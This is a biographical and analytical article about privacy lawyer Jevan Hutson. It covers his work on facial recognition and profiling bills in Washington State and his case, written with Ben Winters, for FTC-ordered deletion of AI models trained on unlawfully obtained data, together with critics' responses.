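# Jevan Hutson: career, policy work and writing on remedies for unlawful AI

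## Education, legal practice and teaching

Jevan Hutson is an American lawyer who works on privacy and technology and teaches at the University of Washington (UW) School of Law in Seattle. He and Ben Winters argued that companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models on unlawfully obtained data should have to delete the models. He has since co-written an article on techniques for removing personal data from a model after training. His UW School of Law directory page, *Jevan Hutson*, lists him as assistant professor of law, Shidler Scholar-in-Residence, director of the Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic, and faculty associate of the university's Tech Policy Lab. He has recently taught privacy law and the clinic, in which students do legislative and policy work for credit.

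### Training and career

Hutson earned a bachelor's degree in art history from Cornell University in 2016 and a master's in information science there in 2017. According to *Jevan Hutson*, his profile on the website of Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm he later joined, he was a teaching assistant at Cornell for a course on information ethics, law and policy, so he was interested in regulating technology before he studied law. He received his law degree (J.D.) from UW in 2020. As a law student he was president of the Student Bar Association, and in 2019–2020 he led AI policy advocacy at the clinic he now directs.

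Hutson worked for several organizations during law school. In 2019 he interned at the Technology & Liberty Project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington and was a summer associate at the law firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe. In 2020 he clerked in the Seattle office of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. His biography on the lawyer-ranking site Best Lawyers, *Jevan Hutson*, also lists an undated legal internship at Nintendo of America.

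Washington State admitted him to practice in 2020. He joined Orrick's cybersecurity, privacy and data group as an associate in 2021 and moved within the year to Hintze Law, another Seattle firm, where he stayed until 2024. The month he moved to Davis Wright Tremaine is not on record, but Hintze Law had him on its training programme for other lawyers on March 20, 2024, and the earliest dated article on his Davis Wright Tremaine profile, about Colorado's new AI statute, is from May 20.

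Hutson also worked at Microsoft, on privacy, safety and regulatory affairs, and at Meta, on AI policy. Davis Wright Tremaine's biography of him gives no dates for either placement. The Best Lawyers biography calls them secondments, meaning that a law firm temporarily lent him to each company. It was written while he was at Hintze Law, which places both between 2021 and early 2024. Neither biography makes clear which firm lent him or for how long.

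He started teaching before he left full-time practice. His Best Lawyers biography describes him as co-teaching a technology law and public policy clinic but does not name the law school. In 2024, UW School of Law's *New Additions in Clinical Law* announced him as the clinic's next director, succeeding Bill Covington, his former teacher, who was retiring. The school's *Celebrating New Faculty, Deans* lists him as an acting assistant professor for the 2024–25 academic year.

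For a time, Hutson was both an associate at Davis Wright Tremaine and an acting assistant professor. He was still at the firm in the spring of 2025 and had probably left by the autumn. The newest article on his page at the firm is dated March 20, 2025. That spring the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a professional body for people who work in privacy and AI governance, gave him an award, and the first version of its award page lists both jobs. Another winner's firm announced its partner's award on April 23 (DLA Piper, 2025). IAPP's older speaker profile also lists both jobs (IAPP, *Jevan Hutson*), while the newer one lists only the university job and includes talks up to September 2025 (IAPP, *Jevan Hutson*). None of these profiles says when he left the firm, and IAPP may have been slow to update its page.

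The word "acting" was removed from Hutson's title in 2026. In an episode of UW School of Law's podcast, which the school's *Discovery* listing dates to March 19, 2026, the host introduced him as an "incoming assistant professor". Hutson called himself "a practicing privacy attorney" but named no firm. UW School of Law's *Faculty & Scholarship* lists a *Seattle Times* story from October 31 of that year, on AI systems that answer nonemergency call lines, which quotes him as an assistant professor of law.

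### Work for technology companies

Hutson's biographies call for some caution, because law firms write them to attract clients. The phrase "respected expert and thought leader" appears in the Best Lawyers, Davis Wright Tremaine and IAPP texts, and differs only in its first word in UW's announcements. His employers seem to have reused the same copy, so it is weak evidence of his standing. The lists of tasks are more useful because they show what a privacy lawyer does for a technology company.

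Some of Hutson's legal work is urgent response to data breaches, in which an intruder steals personal data or a company exposes it by mistake. The company has to find out what happened, whose data was involved and whom it must legally notify. Davis Wright Tremaine says Hutson has coordinated engineers, lawyers and communications staff during such incidents, checked each incident against the notification duties in statutes and contracts, and prepared notices to data protection authorities abroad. The firm also says he led investigations of breaches involving children's data and health information.

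Compliance advice is slower work, in which the lawyer works out which rules apply to which data and what the company must change. The firm's list of laws begins with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general law on personal data, and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). It also includes the privacy statutes of other states, such as Virginia and Colorado, and federal laws on credit reports, medical records and children's online data. A company that operates nationally may fall under most of these at once.

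The third kind of work is AI governance, which in practice means writing a company's internal rules for building and using AI. Hutson's work included procedures for assessing a system's impact before release, standards for fairness and data use, and guidelines on research access to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. He also advised on the launch of a generative AI product whose maker Davis Wright Tremaine does not name. The firm lists all of this as experience from before he joined, so he did the work at his earlier firms and during the two placements.

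This history matters for his later articles because the companies he advised are of the kind that stand to lose a model under the remedy he and Winters defend, and he still looks at the problem partly from a company's side. On the podcast he said he would love to see machine unlearning, the family of techniques for removing or suppressing the influence of chosen training data, used by any organisation he advised. The company's lawyer could then show how the data would be removed when a customer's request or a regulator's inquiry arrives.

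### The law and the technology behind the work

The FTC's power over personal data rests mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a short, general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It applies to privacy because a privacy policy is a statement to customers. If a company says it collects their photographs for one purpose and then uses them for another, or collects more than it disclosed, the FTC can treat the mismatch as deception. Section 5 also covers exaggerated claims about AI. In UW School of Law's 2024 interview *Legal Issues with AI*, Hutson pointed to the FTC's action against DoNotPay, which had marketed an automated "AI lawyer" for disputing traffic tickets. Since 2019 the FTC has also ordered several companies to delete models they built from unlawfully collected data, and those orders are the starting point of his article with Winters.

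Individuals, rather than regulators, invoke a right to deletion. Under the GDPR, the CCPA and similar laws, a person can ask an organisation to erase the data it holds about them, and the organisation must comply unless an exception applies. This is fairly simple with a conventional database, because staff can search for the person's name or account number and erase the matching records.

A trained model has no such records. It is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. During training, the developer's software runs examples through the program, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. One person's résumé may therefore have shifted a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and each of those parameters also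 reflects countless other documents. Erasing the original file doesn't change the parameters. "It's not a filing cabinet," Hutson said on the podcast. The personal data may still matter, because some models can reproduce pieces of their training data.

Hutson has studied how much personal data ends up in AI training sets. He and colleagues in computer science audited a small slice of DataComp CommonPool, a very large public collection of captioned images that developers use for training. From that slice, he said, they estimated that the whole collection contained upwards of 187,000 résumés of real people. They also found credit cards, social security numbers and pictures of children. People have downloaded such collections millions of times, so a company that receives a deletion request may have trained on the person's data without ever dealing with them.

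### The clinic

The Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic existed long before Hutson became involved with it. NWLawyer (2019), the state bar's magazine, described it as more than 15 years old and one of only a handful of its kind. About a dozen students took part in the year the magazine covered, including one who worked on autonomous vehicles. Second- and third-year law students research a technology policy question, draft bills or recommendations, and take them to the relevant officials. UW School of Law's *Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic* credits past students with drafting legislation that led to a state privacy office, contributing to a state law against non-consensual pornography, and helping to amend Seattle's surveillance ordinance.

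The best-documented project under Hutson is research for Washington State's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, which the Attorney General's Office administers. According to UW School of Law's *UW Law Students Help Shape Washington's AI Policy*, the office asked for background research, particularly on court decisions and pending lawsuits about AI, and eight students did it under his direction. One summarised federal, state and local civil rights laws and how agencies enforce them. Another built a spreadsheet of AI bills in other states, marking which had passed, been vetoed or died in committee. Others looked at regulation abroad and at harms such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition.

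The students did the first part of their work in autumn 2024, and the task force published its first report that December. In the report, the Attorney General's Office thanked the clinic for "invaluable research assistance", which is good evidence that the office used the research. The school goes further, claiming that the work had a "tremendous outcome" on the report, but it does not identify any recommendation that came from the students.

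Three other projects from 2024–25 are closer to Hutson's long-standing subjects. In the first, students were to send public records requests to police agencies across the state, asking whether they use emotion recognition or sentiment analysis, software that infers a person's feelings from a face, a voice or a text. In the second, they were to send similar requests to the state's Department of Corrections about its monitoring of social media. In the third, they were to compare how Washington, Texas and Illinois enforce their laws on biometric data, which are measurements of the body such as face scans and fingerprints. Hutson chose these topics for students to investigate, but the clinic describes only plans for reports with recommendations to lawmakers and gives no results.

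### The 2025 award and recent subjects

Hutson was one of six recipients of the IAPP Leadership Award in 2025, according to IAPP. Another was the association's managing director in Washington, D.C. The association gives the award for a continuing commitment to "the growth and visibility" of the privacy, AI governance and cybersecurity law professions, so it recognises service to a profession more than any particular piece of scholarship. Earlier winners include Julie Brill, then an FTC commissioner, and the privacy scholar Danielle Citron, the only recipient in 2024.

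His talks are a better guide to his current work. From November 2023 to September 2024 he spoke on or moderated three panels about deleting models, two of them titled "Ripping Out the Machine". No later talk in UW School of Law's list has model deletion in its title. Instead, he has regularly spoken to judges and court lawyers. He spoke on AI in the courts at the Annual Judicial Conference in September 2025, and on AI in the court of appeals at a conference on appellate practice in March 2026. Earlier that month he gave a talk called "Teens, Trust, & Chatbots" at a Georgia bar forum and, three days later, one on machine unlearning at a computer vision conference, where the audience would have been mostly engineers.

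This interest in chatbots has since led to a research project. In December 2026, UW Human Centered Design & Engineering's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026) announced a study of how to make chatbots safer for people who turn to them for companionship and emotional support. Hutson leads it with Emily Tseng, who studies digital safety at UW, and William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Google, which makes chatbots itself, funded the study with a $100,000 gift. The gift is unrestricted, which normally means the donor sets no conditions on its use. Hutson is responsible for the legal questions of which rules now shape the safeguards that companies build into chatbots and how far the US Constitution limits what lawmakers can require.

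## Early research and advocacy on dating platforms, facial recognition and profiling

As a law student in 2018, long before the chatbot project, Hutson was lead author of a paper on discrimination in online dating. He then turned to facial recognition and to software that supposedly judges people's character. At first he asked companies to redesign their products, but by 2022 he was asking lawmakers to ban some products.

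### Dating platforms

In *Debiasing Desire* (2018), Hutson and three co-authors at Cornell, Jessie Taft, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, reviewed the design of popular American dating and hookup apps, which they called "intimate platforms", to see which features might worsen or reduce bias between users. They relied on existing studies of online dating. According to Lefkowitz (2018), in *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends*, one study found that Black men and women were ten times more likely to message white people than white people were to message them, and another found that people who received a message from someone of another race went on to have more interracial exchanges than they otherwise would have. *Debiasing Desire* concluded that culture and the apps themselves help shape what people want. "Serendipity is lost when people are able to filter other people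 out," Hutson said.

Their proposals covered search filters, matching algorithms and community rules. An app could remove race as a search filter and let users search by political views, relationship history or education. It could also create its own categories, as the Japan-based gay app 9Monsters does by sorting users into nine kinds of fictional monster. The proposals included matching algorithms because these can separate users by race even when they haven't asked for it. In 2016 a BuzzFeed reporter found that CoffeeMeetsBagel showed users only people of their own race, even if they had stated no preference. *A qualitative, network-centric method for modeling socio-technical systems* lists among the paper's proposals a mechanism to make search results more racially diverse. The gay dating app Hornet already had a community rule barring users from mentioning race or racial preferences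 in their profiles.

Hutson and his co-authors argued that such changes would leave users free to choose. That is easier to accept for a community message than for removing a race filter. Some people, particularly members of an oppressed group, have good reasons to look for a partner of their own race. Without the filter, they could still turn anyone down, but they would lose a tool for finding such a partner.

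Researchers also dispute whether the changes would work. In a sociological study of racial bias in online dating, Ashton Anderson and colleagues concluded that more opportunities to meet would not necessarily change whom people end up with, because many users prefer their own race. Ionescu, Hannák and Joseph (2021) tested the question with a simulation in *An Agent-based Model to Evaluate Interventions on Online Dating Platforms*. They started with 300 artificial daters of two races and added four more each simulated day for about five simulated years. Each dater searched, sent messages, and stayed in or left relationships according to preferences that shifted with experience and social norms. Removing only the race filter raised the interracial share of long-term relationships from 10.5% to 18.3%. Other changes did less, and the results depended on what the researchers assumed about the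 surrounding society. The changes that worked also tended to conflict with the platform's commercial interests.

A simulation of this kind can compare design changes under stated assumptions, but it can't show how real users would behave. In *Not Just a Preference*, Ma and Gajos ran an online experiment with people on a mock dating site. Swiping and match scores led to racially biased choices even among participants who said they had not considered race. This result supports the premise of *Debiasing Desire* that design affects bias, but not every remedy the paper proposes.

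In the paper, Hutson and his co-authors urged companies to act because they thought regulation was unlikely any time soon, as courts and legislatures were reluctant to interfere in intimate relationships. Hutson complained to Lefkowitz that a bar in North Dakota with ten customers a day had more civil rights duties than a platform with nine million daily visitors. He repeated the appeal to companies in *What dating apps are doing to fight bias* (2019), a short article for the news site Axios, writing that platforms "cannot remain neutral".

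Hutson was more wary of the state in his second study of dating apps, *Surveillance, Stigma & Sociotechnical Design for HIV* (Liang, Hutson and Keyes, 2020). It examined 49 apps from the list of top-grossing social networking apps in Apple's US store. Only six, all made for queer users, had an explicit option for disclosing HIV status. Four discussed HIV in their privacy policies, and only Grindr and Hornet expressly ruled out sharing that information with third parties, though Hornet made an exception where the law required it. None dealt with the legal risk to users, although 34 states had at some point enacted criminal laws or longer sentences aimed at people with HIV. The paper's main argument was that a feature meant to help two users talk honestly also leaves the company with a record that the police can obtain, so a design that reduces stigma between users can expose them to prosecution.

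### Facial recognition bills in Washington State

On February 6, 2019, Hutson testified in Olympia in favour of Washington House Bill (HB) 1654, on government use of facial recognition. The Washington State Legislature's staff report on the bill, *HB 1654* (2019), lists him among the supporters with Os Keyes, his later co-author on the HIV study, and Shankar Narayan of the ACLU of Washington. Emma Scher, reporting on the hearing for the WNPA Olympia News Bureau, quoted him calling face surveillance "a far more powerful technology with the potential to amplify existing biases".

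As Scher described it, the bill would have required agencies to get a warrant before using the technology to monitor public footage, and barred them from using it on police body camera video. The House technology committee's version replaced the warrant requirement with probable cause, meaning adequate grounds to suspect a crime, and kept the body camera ban. Agencies would have had to delete unlawfully obtained facial recognition data as soon as they discovered the violation, and courts could not have admitted it as evidence.

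The supporters argued that the systems misidentified women, people of color and transgender people more often. They also said that even an unbiased system would make people afraid to speak or gather in public. The police chiefs' association replied that officers treat a match as a lead, much like an anonymous tip. A Microsoft representative testified too, but the staff report lists her as neither for nor against.

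The House Appropriations Committee then produced a narrower version, the Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1654* (2019), which provided only that police could not treat a facial recognition match as their sole basis for probable cause. This version did not become law either.

Part of the dispute was over how to define facial recognition. HB 1654 covered software that identifies a face and software that analyses a face to judge mood, state of mind or dangerousness. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) later pointed out that competing bills backed by large technology firms left out the second kind. Those bills would not have covered a shop's software for guessing which customers looked dishonest if it did not identify anyone by name.

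In January 2020, Hutson, by then the clinic's lead policy advocate for facial recognition and AI, spoke against the Washington Privacy Act, a general consumer data bill, at a hearing. According to IAPP's *Washington state holds hearing on proposed privacy bill*, he objected that the bill would stop cities from passing stronger laws on facial recognition and would not let consumers sue. The bill also failed.

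### The 2020 profiling bill

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2644*, also from January 2020, defined "artificial intelligence-enabled profiling" as an automated or partly automated process that analyses someone's external or internal characteristics to infer or categorise certain things about them. These included state of mind, character, political affiliation, immigration status and employability.

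The bill would have prohibited such profiling in places of public accommodation, which in Washington law include shops, restaurants, schools, hospitals and government offices. It would also have prohibited the use of such profiling in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on jobs, housing, loans or criminal justice. Both prohibitions would have applied to public agencies as well as companies. A person harmed by a violation could have sued for at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and at least $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

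The Washington State House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis HB 2644* (2020) lists a hearing for January 28. The bill did not leave committee, and a Washington State Legislature record marks it "NO ACTION" there. It's unclear whether the clinic helped write it. The bill's text and the staff analysis name five representatives as sponsors and don't mention the clinic. Stark and Hutson, who present the bill as a model, credit it to members of the House.

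Another bill that session, HB 2856, would have imposed a three-year moratorium on facial recognition, but it also did not pass. Its sponsor said in the Washington House Democrats' *Facial Recognition Moratorium* that it would cover government agencies and private companies.

The legislature did pass Senate Bill (SB) 6280, which took a milder approach. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report*, the bill set requirements and limits for government use of facial recognition. Agencies that meet the conditions may use the technology. HB 2856 would have barred agencies from using it for three years regardless of their precautions, and HB 2644 would have applied even to private employers that never used facial recognition to identify anyone.

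In 2021, a Washington bill, SB 5116, revived the idea of banning AI-enabled profiling, but only by government. GeekWire reported that it would have stopped agencies from profiling people in public spaces and from letting software make final decisions that affected a resident's constitutional or legal rights. Ben Winters, then a fellow at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, testified for the bill and later wrote about model deletion with Hutson. The bill would also have required regular public reports on the state's automated systems (EPIC, 2021). It failed but led to a state working group on automated decisions. A successor bill, SB 5356, stalled in a Senate committee two years later despite overwhelmingly favourable testimony, according to the Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state*.

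### Physiognomic AI

Hutson made his fullest case for a ban in an article with Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of computing at Western University in Canada. Hutson and five co-authors had argued this more briefly in *Public (AI)ccomodations* (2021), writing that no scientific consensus supports inferring a person's character or future from their face or movements.

Physiognomy is the practice of inferring character from appearance. Stark and Hutson define physiognomic AI as the use of software to infer or rank a person's "body composition, protected class status, perceived character, capabilities, and future social outcomes" from physical or behavioural characteristics. "Protected class status" means traits such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. They also say that any computer system using AI meets this definition, but they can't have meant this literally,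 since it would include spam filters. Their examples are narrower and involve inferences from the face, voice, gait, heart rate or patterns of behaviour.

Stark and Hutson compare what phrenologists sold with what technology companies sell now. In a lecture in the 1870s, the American phrenologist Lorenzo Niles Fowler listed twelve uses for the practice, including choosing servants, treating criminals and finding a compatible spouse. They match these uses to current products for hiring, policing and dating. Like today's vendors, many phrenologists presented their work as progressive and fairer than ordinary human judgement.

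Hiring is the clearest case. In 1852 the newspaper editor Horace Greeley proposed using phrenology to select trainmen and so reduce railway accidents. The company Inclusive.hr has claimed to measure how "adventurous" or "resourceful" an applicant is from a thirty-second recording of their face and voice. HireVue, a larger firm in the same business, dropped facial analysis in 2021 but continued to analyse intonation and behaviour. Stark and Hutson argue that people do not have a fixed quantity of adventurousness, that the trait is weak evidence of whether they can do the job, and that facial expressions are practically useless as a measure of either.

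The history alone doesn't prove that a modern system fails, because a discredited method and a sound one can have the same purpose. The authors cite stronger evidence on facial expressions, a review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, which found that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. But their definition also covers software that estimates age and gender, such as the cameras shopping centres have tested on customers, and this software doesn't need any theory of character. The case for banning it has to rest on the claim, which the authors make, that sorting people this way is unjust even when the estimates are accurate.

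They propose a categorical ban and several legal routes to it. Lawmakers could declare the practice unfair and deceptive in itself, as HB 2644 would have done for profiling. They could also add it to the practices forbidden by biometric privacy laws such as Illinois's, or prohibit it in places of public accommodation. The first route matters because, since 1980, the FTC has judged unfairness mainly by whether a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Without a general rule, regulators would have to argue over the evidence for each product. Such a rule has an old precedent in some American cities, which made it illegal to practise phrenology for money.

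Stark and Hutson also reject procedural safeguards such as notice, consent and human review. They ask readers to imagine phrenologists with calipers working throughout public life, a practice that would be unacceptable even if a supervisor checked the measurements. The same reasoning counts against laws like SB 6280, which let a practice continue under conditions.

The most serious objection is that the definition groups harmless tools with harmful ones. Stark and Hutson raise this criticism in a footnote and accept it. They answer that many ordinary technologies rely on physiognomic assumptions, and that every instance could discriminate and so needs close scrutiny. That is a good argument for scrutiny, but it isn't enough to justify a ban. An app that tells a blind user whether a friend is smiling could also make biased mistakes, yet few people would want to outlaw it.

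Their reply on accessibility doesn't resolve the problem. They point out that AI exam monitoring threatens the rights of disabled students, which is a reason to ban exam monitoring, but they dismiss assistive uses by comparing them to the good intentions of phrenologists. They also quote with approval the European data protection authorities' call for prohibitions, yet those authorities made an exception for some health uses of emotion recognition. A ban with similar exceptions would be easier to defend, though lawmakers would have to decide which uses to exempt, and companies would lobby for their own.

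A ban applies before anyone is harmed, and a regulator enforcing it doesn't have to prove that a product injured a particular person. But a legislature has to pass it first, and Washington's legislature passed none of the bans described here. A remedy after the fact can rest on existing law, such as the general prohibition on deceptive practices, and doesn't require lawmakers to decide in advance which technologies are acceptable. But someone has to discover the violation, and by then the company may have profited from it for years. HB 1654 combined the two approaches, with limits on use and a duty to delete data an agency had obtained in breach of them. Deleting the data may not be enough if someone has already trained a model on it.

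## The case for deleting models, written with Ben Winters

Hutson's answer to that problem is to make the company delete the model as well. He and Ben Winters, who had testified for Washington's SB 5116 in 2021, made the case in *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, a 2024 article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review. They argue that harmful AI models "can and should be broken and more specifically, deleted". The title plays on a television modelling contest, and the article opens with a quote from the contest's host, Tyra Banks.

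### The authors and the article

Winters graduated from Cardozo law school in New York in 2019. When the article appeared in January 2024, he was senior counsel at EPIC and led its AI and Human Rights Project. He then worked on algorithmic harm in the policy section of the US Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Ben Winters*. Winters wrote in *CFA State AI & Privacy Update # 1* (2025) that he had joined the federation the previous October. He is its director of AI and data privacy, and in that role he criticised the White House's AI policy framework in *CFA Comment on White House National AI Policy Framework* (2026).

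Hutson was then at Hintze Law. A note to the article says that the views are his own and don't necessarily reflect those of any current or former employer or client. Lawyers routinely add such notes, but companies like his clients had little to gain from the proposal, so the article is unlikely to be advocacy for them.

Hutson and Winters had presented a draft at We Robot, an annual conference on law and robotics, held at UW in September 2022. UW School of Law's *Coming This Fall* (2022) lists both as speakers. The programme, copied by a Norwegian blog in *Flott tittel på en robotkonferanse, We Robot 2022, og interessant program* (2022), gives the draft's subtitle as "Algorithmic Disgorgement". By publication the subtitle was "Model Deletion". Both names refer to the same remedy, but "disgorgement" is also an established legal term for making wrongdoers give up their profits, and critics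 have since argued that the term doesn't fit model deletion.

### How the Everalbum order worked

The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum, maker of the photo storage app Ever, shows how the remedy works. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), the company told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but only users in a few places, including Illinois and Texas, had that choice. Everalbum also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts and believed their pictures were gone. It used customers' photos to train facial recognition for the app and for business clients.

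The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Within 90 days, it had to delete the face embeddings of everyone who had not expressly agreed to them. A face embedding is a set of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face.

The same 90-day deadline applied to what the order called "Affected Work Product", meaning "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. The order counted a photograph of a face as biometric information, so it covered models trained on ordinary snapshots. Everalbum could keep an embedding if the user consented, but the order had no such exception for existing models. The definition also included photos from users who had been given a real choice, so the company could not have kept a model by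 showing that it had obtained most of the pictures fairly.

For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material that another law or a pending lawsuit required it to preserve, but it had to describe what it kept and why. The FTC could demand records and interview staff. But the order did not require an outside expert to search the company's servers, and a model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so the FTC had to rely a good deal on the company's honesty.

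Everalbum neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it gave up its right to challenge the order in court. The order became final on May 6, 2021.

### The other FTC orders

The FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. According to Daniel Wilf-Townsend's *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), the firm falsely told Facebook users that it did not collect identifiable information, then used their data to train ad-targeting algorithms. The FTC ordered it to destroy the algorithms along with the data.

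The FTC was more lenient with Google that year. It fined the company for collecting children's data on YouTube without parental consent but let it keep what it had built with the data. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, dissented because the fine left Google with an algorithm that the illegally collected data had made more valuable. He later called the Everalbum order "an important course correction".

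In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, over a weight-loss app that collected children's data unlawfully. Orders against the camera maker Ring and the education company Edmodo followed in 2023. Ring had to delete its affected models "unless such deletion is technically infeasible", an exception that Everalbum's order did not include. In 2024 the FTC used the remedy against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the data company X-Mode and the software firm Avast, and in January 2025 against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics.

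That makes ten orders. Hutson has put the number at about nine, which is exactly right if he was leaving out Cambridge Analytica. Counts vary because some writers include a 2023 settlement over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant. A CyberScoop report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre groups it with the deletion cases. Wilf-Townsend leaves it out because the settlement stopped Amazon from using children's recordings in future models but did not make it destroy any existing models.

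### Why delete the model

A company that has to delete only the data keeps most of what it wanted the data for. Everalbum collected faces to build a facial recognition product, and once the product worked, it could have deleted the photos and lost little. The legal scholar Tiffany Li calls the imprint that remains in the model an "algorithmic shadow". Hutson and Winters therefore want deletion to extend to the datasets, algorithms, models and other materials that the illegally acquired data affected.

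Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown and the remedy's most thorough critic, accepts this part of the argument and adds to it. He notes that Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 memorised training examples from ChatGPT. A model can also infer someone's health or sexual orientation, even if that person's data was never in the training set. And a company that keeps an old model can use it to help train the next one.

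Hutson and Winters also argue that the threat of deletion would discourage companies from collecting data recklessly and give them a reason to account for what is in their datasets. A company can budget for a fine, and regulators find it hard to set one high enough to hurt a large firm. The FTC often can't fine a company at all for a first deception. The Supreme Court narrowed the agency's options further in 2021, ruling in *AMG Capital Management* that the FTC could not recover money for past violations through its main power to seek injunctions.

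In *AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls* (2025), a review for the online journal Jotwell, the law professor Margot Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have been building a replacement for the tools they were losing. This could explain why the FTC used deletion more often after 2021, but not the remedy's origin, since the Cambridge Analytica order came two years before the ruling.

The claim about deterrence is a prediction, and ten settlements provide little evidence for or against it. Wilf-Townsend thinks the models in the early cases were fairly specialised tools. Nobody yet knows how a leading AI company would behave if it thought it might lose its main product.

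Hutson and Winters describe deletion as a "lever for law enforcement", which leaves its use mainly to regulators. Li would go further and make it an individual right under privacy law. Private plaintiffs would then have every reason to pursue trivial violations that a regulator can let go. If losing a small claim could force a company to delete its most valuable model, the company may settle for far more than the claim is worth. Regulators are the safer choice, though Wilf-Townsend doubts that anyone can rely on their restraint as more agencies take up the remedy.

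### One bad record in a billion

Suppose a company trains a model on a billion records, one of which it obtained unlawfully. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, it would have to destroy the whole model, because it built the model "in part" with unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this the "no bad bytes" rule.

His own example is Shakespeare, whose complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 13 trillion. If using Shakespeare had been unlawful, about ninety parts in a billion of the training data would be tainted. The single bad record is one part in a billion. Training GPT-4 cost $78 million by one estimate, and a billionth of that is about eight cents.

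The law of disgorgement can't justify destroying the model in such a case, because it takes away the net profit a wrongdoer made from the wrong, and here there is hardly any. Calling the remedy "model deletion" avoids a misleading analogy but does not reduce the penalty. Hutson and Winters did consider the drawbacks of their proposal, and Wilf-Townsend lists their discussion among the three most detailed before his own.

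One argument for a strict rule is that if courts ordered deletion only above some threshold, a company could protect itself by mixing stolen data with a larger amount of lawful data. Everalbum had combined its users' faces with public datasets. But Wilf-Townsend's approach would probably have led to deletion there too, because rivals could get the public pictures as easily as Everalbum could, so most of the commercial value probably came from the users' photos.

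The strict rule undermines its own purpose when applied to very large models. Developers train these models on material from all over the web, and Hutson's audit of CommonPool found how much personal data such collections contain. Not all of it is unlawful to use, but few developers could vouch for every record. If one unlawful record is enough to require deletion, a careful company gains little over a careless one, and the regulator's choice of whom to pursue matters more than what each company did.

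Eight cents doesn't fully measure the wrong either. The one record might be a woman's home address, which the model could give to a man who is stalking her. The harm to her would be severe, even though the company gained almost nothing from the record. Even so, the obvious remedy is to stop the model from producing the address, by filtering its answers or by machine unlearning. Deleting the model would also protect her, but everyone else who relied on it would lose it.

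Wilf-Townsend wants courts to ask first how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data. Even if the data contributed little, deletion could still be right, depending on how culpable the company was, who would be harmed by keeping or destroying the model, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Kaminski objects that this brings back the valuation problems that make deletion attractive. She is right about intermediate cases, where perhaps a tenth of the data is unlawful and experts could argue for years over what it contributed. But a court would not need an exact figure for Cambridge Analytica, or for a model with one unlawful record in a billion. The test also lets courts treat a company that knowingly took data more harshly than one that collected some by accident, a distinction the "no bad bytes" rule does not make.

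### Unlawful data and harmful use

Hutson and Winters call for deleting "harmful" models, but their two opening examples are about how a company got its data, and neither shows that the finished model hurt anyone. In one, a business misleads users about training facial recognition on their photos. In the other, an app collects children's data without verifiable parental consent and uses it to train nutrition models.

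Christina Lee, another legal scholar, argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* that these are different problems and need different remedies. Kaminski reviews her article alongside Wilf-Townsend's. The first remedy concerns how a model was made, and takes away what a company gained by breaking the law. The second addresses the model's effects on people and, like a product recall, doesn't depend on anyone having done wrong. Under the first, a shop's accurate facial recognition system would have to be deleted if its maker had trained it on stolen photos, but a system that kept mistaking innocent customers for thieves could stay in use if its maker had paid for every picture.

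Lee sees the Rite Aid order as the point where the FTC began to mix the two. The agency accused the chain of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as criminals, which is a complaint about use. Yet the deletion clause covered customers' images and any models derived from them, and Rite Aid had to tell third parties that had received the data to delete their models too. Because Rite Aid had obtained its system from another company, the clause could miss the model that made the mistakes and require the deletion of models that had made none.

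A recall also lets a regulator start with a warning label or a repair and move up to a halt in production and refunds if the danger requires it. The EU's AI Act already lets European authorities order the recall or withdrawal of an AI system. Hutson and Winters's case for deletion is strongest when a company took data unlawfully to build a particular product. A recall makes more sense for a harmful model that was developed lawfully.

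Lee also objects that the company that broke the law may not own the model. Developers often build on models made by other firms, so deletion can do little harm to the wrongdoer while ruining a product whose maker did nothing wrong. A hospital that had adapted a general model to summarise patients' notes could lose its tool because of a dispute over somebody else's photographs.

### The remedy in 2026

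The FTC has become much less inclined to require deletion. On March 30, 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. Meador said "all options" remained open but that a remedy has to solve the problem. The FTC had also settled a children's privacy case with Disney for $10 million without requiring any deletion. In a separate case that did not involve deletion, it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company. Hogan Lovells interprets that decision as a sign of a new approach to AI enforcement in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*.

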